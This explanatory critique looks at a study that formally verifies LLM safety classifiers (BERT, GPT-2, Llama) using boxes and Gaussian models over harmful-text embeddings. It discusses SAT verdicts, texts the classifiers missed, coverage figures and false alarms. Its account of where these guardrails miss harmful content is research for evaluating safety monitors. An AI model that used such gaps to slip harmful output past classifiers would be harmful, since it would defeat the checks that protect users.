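The conversion preserves the order of values, so the lowest score in the box comes from z_min. The IBP rule for an affine layer gives z_min, and it is exact here because only the conversion follows the layer. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is 0.5, and the box is [0.2, 1.0] by [0.1, 0.6], then z_min is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3, which gives a score of 0.57. The box passes (UNSAT) at 0.48, the threshold chosen for BERT, and fails (SAT) at 0.80, the threshold chosen for Llama.

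Kezins and colleagues defined harm using the internal vectors of 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They drew one rotated box around all the vectors and, in a second version, separate boxes around clusters of similar ones. The solver returned SAT for all three classifiers in both versions, at two thresholds. They published one verdict for each set of boxes, so some individual clusters may have passed.

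The SAT verdicts for the single boxes were unavoidable because the classifiers had already missed some of the 10,000 texts, and any box that contains the vector of a missed text contains an error. The scores of missed texts were as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Kezins and colleagues cite these texts as evidence that the errors are real, and some are, but running the classifier on the texts is enough to find those errors. The box check would add more if the researchers first removed the missed texts and then tested whether the rest of the region was safe.

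### Why a SAT point may match no prompt

The point that fails the check is a vector rather than a text. It is a corner of the box, and each of its coordinates may come from a different harmful text. A transformer can produce only certain combinations of coordinates, and the calculation does not ensure that this is one of them. Even if some prompt did produce that vector, many layers of processing separate the two, and Kezins and colleagues consider it impossible to recover the text from the vector.

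The boxes also leave out much of what they should contain. In a separate test, the researchers built a box from 9,900 harmful texts and checked 100 others. For Llama, only 23% of the new texts fell inside. The researchers attribute this to Llama spreading harmful content over a wide and scattered region, but the number of dimensions explains part of it. In any one coordinate, a new text has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, and if these were independent, a new text would fall inside the box only about 44% of the time. With 768 coordinates, as in the smallest version of GPT-2, the figure would be 86%, close to the 83% found for GPT-2.

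Kezins and colleagues trained the three classifiers for the study on a publicly available safety dataset, with one or two passes through the data, and all the experiments took about four hours of GPU time. They discuss systems such as Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but did not test any deployed product. The results are evidence about the method and these three models, and a commercial guardrail trained on other data could behave very differently.

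### Coverage under a Gaussian model

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution. They fitted one or more Gaussians to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of the distribution the classifier would flag. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian, so if component c has weight π_c and gives the final layer a mean of m_c and a standard deviation of s_c, the coverage is

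Σ_c π_c · [ 1 − Φ( (t − m_c) / s_c ) ]

where t is the threshold before conversion to a score and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The researchers calculated coverage at two thresholds. The balanced one gave the best trade-off between catching harmful texts and passing harmless ones on a test set of 100 of each, and the cautious one was low enough to catch all 100 harmful texts.

| Model | Harmful test texts caught, balanced threshold | Gaussian coverage, balanced threshold | Gaussian coverage, cautious threshold |
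|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Llama's two thresholds are the same, so its coverage does not change. Kezins and colleagues call these figures probabilistic certificates, but they are only as reliable as the fitted distribution. BERT's coverage rounds to 100%, even though the classifier gave at least one of the 10,000 harmful texts a score of 0.070, below even its cautious threshold of 0.13.

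The fit also affects the lower figures. For BERT, the researchers used a single Gaussian, so the coverage depends only on the average and spread of the values before conversion. A coverage of 55% means the average is only 0.13 standard deviations above the threshold. But BERT caught 86 of the 100 test texts, perhaps because a minority of very low values pulls the average down, or because the 10,000 texts are harder. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts exceed the threshold would measure coverage without assuming a Gaussian. For Llama, the researchers had too few texts to estimate correlations between coordinates, so they ignored them. Ignoring correlations can make the calculated spread too large or too small.

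The cautious threshold also produces many false alarms, which the coverage figures do not include. At that setting, BERT flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts and GPT-2 flagged 83. A guardrail that flagged everything would have perfect coverage, just as a classifier that always predicts "positive" would pass every box in safeNLP.
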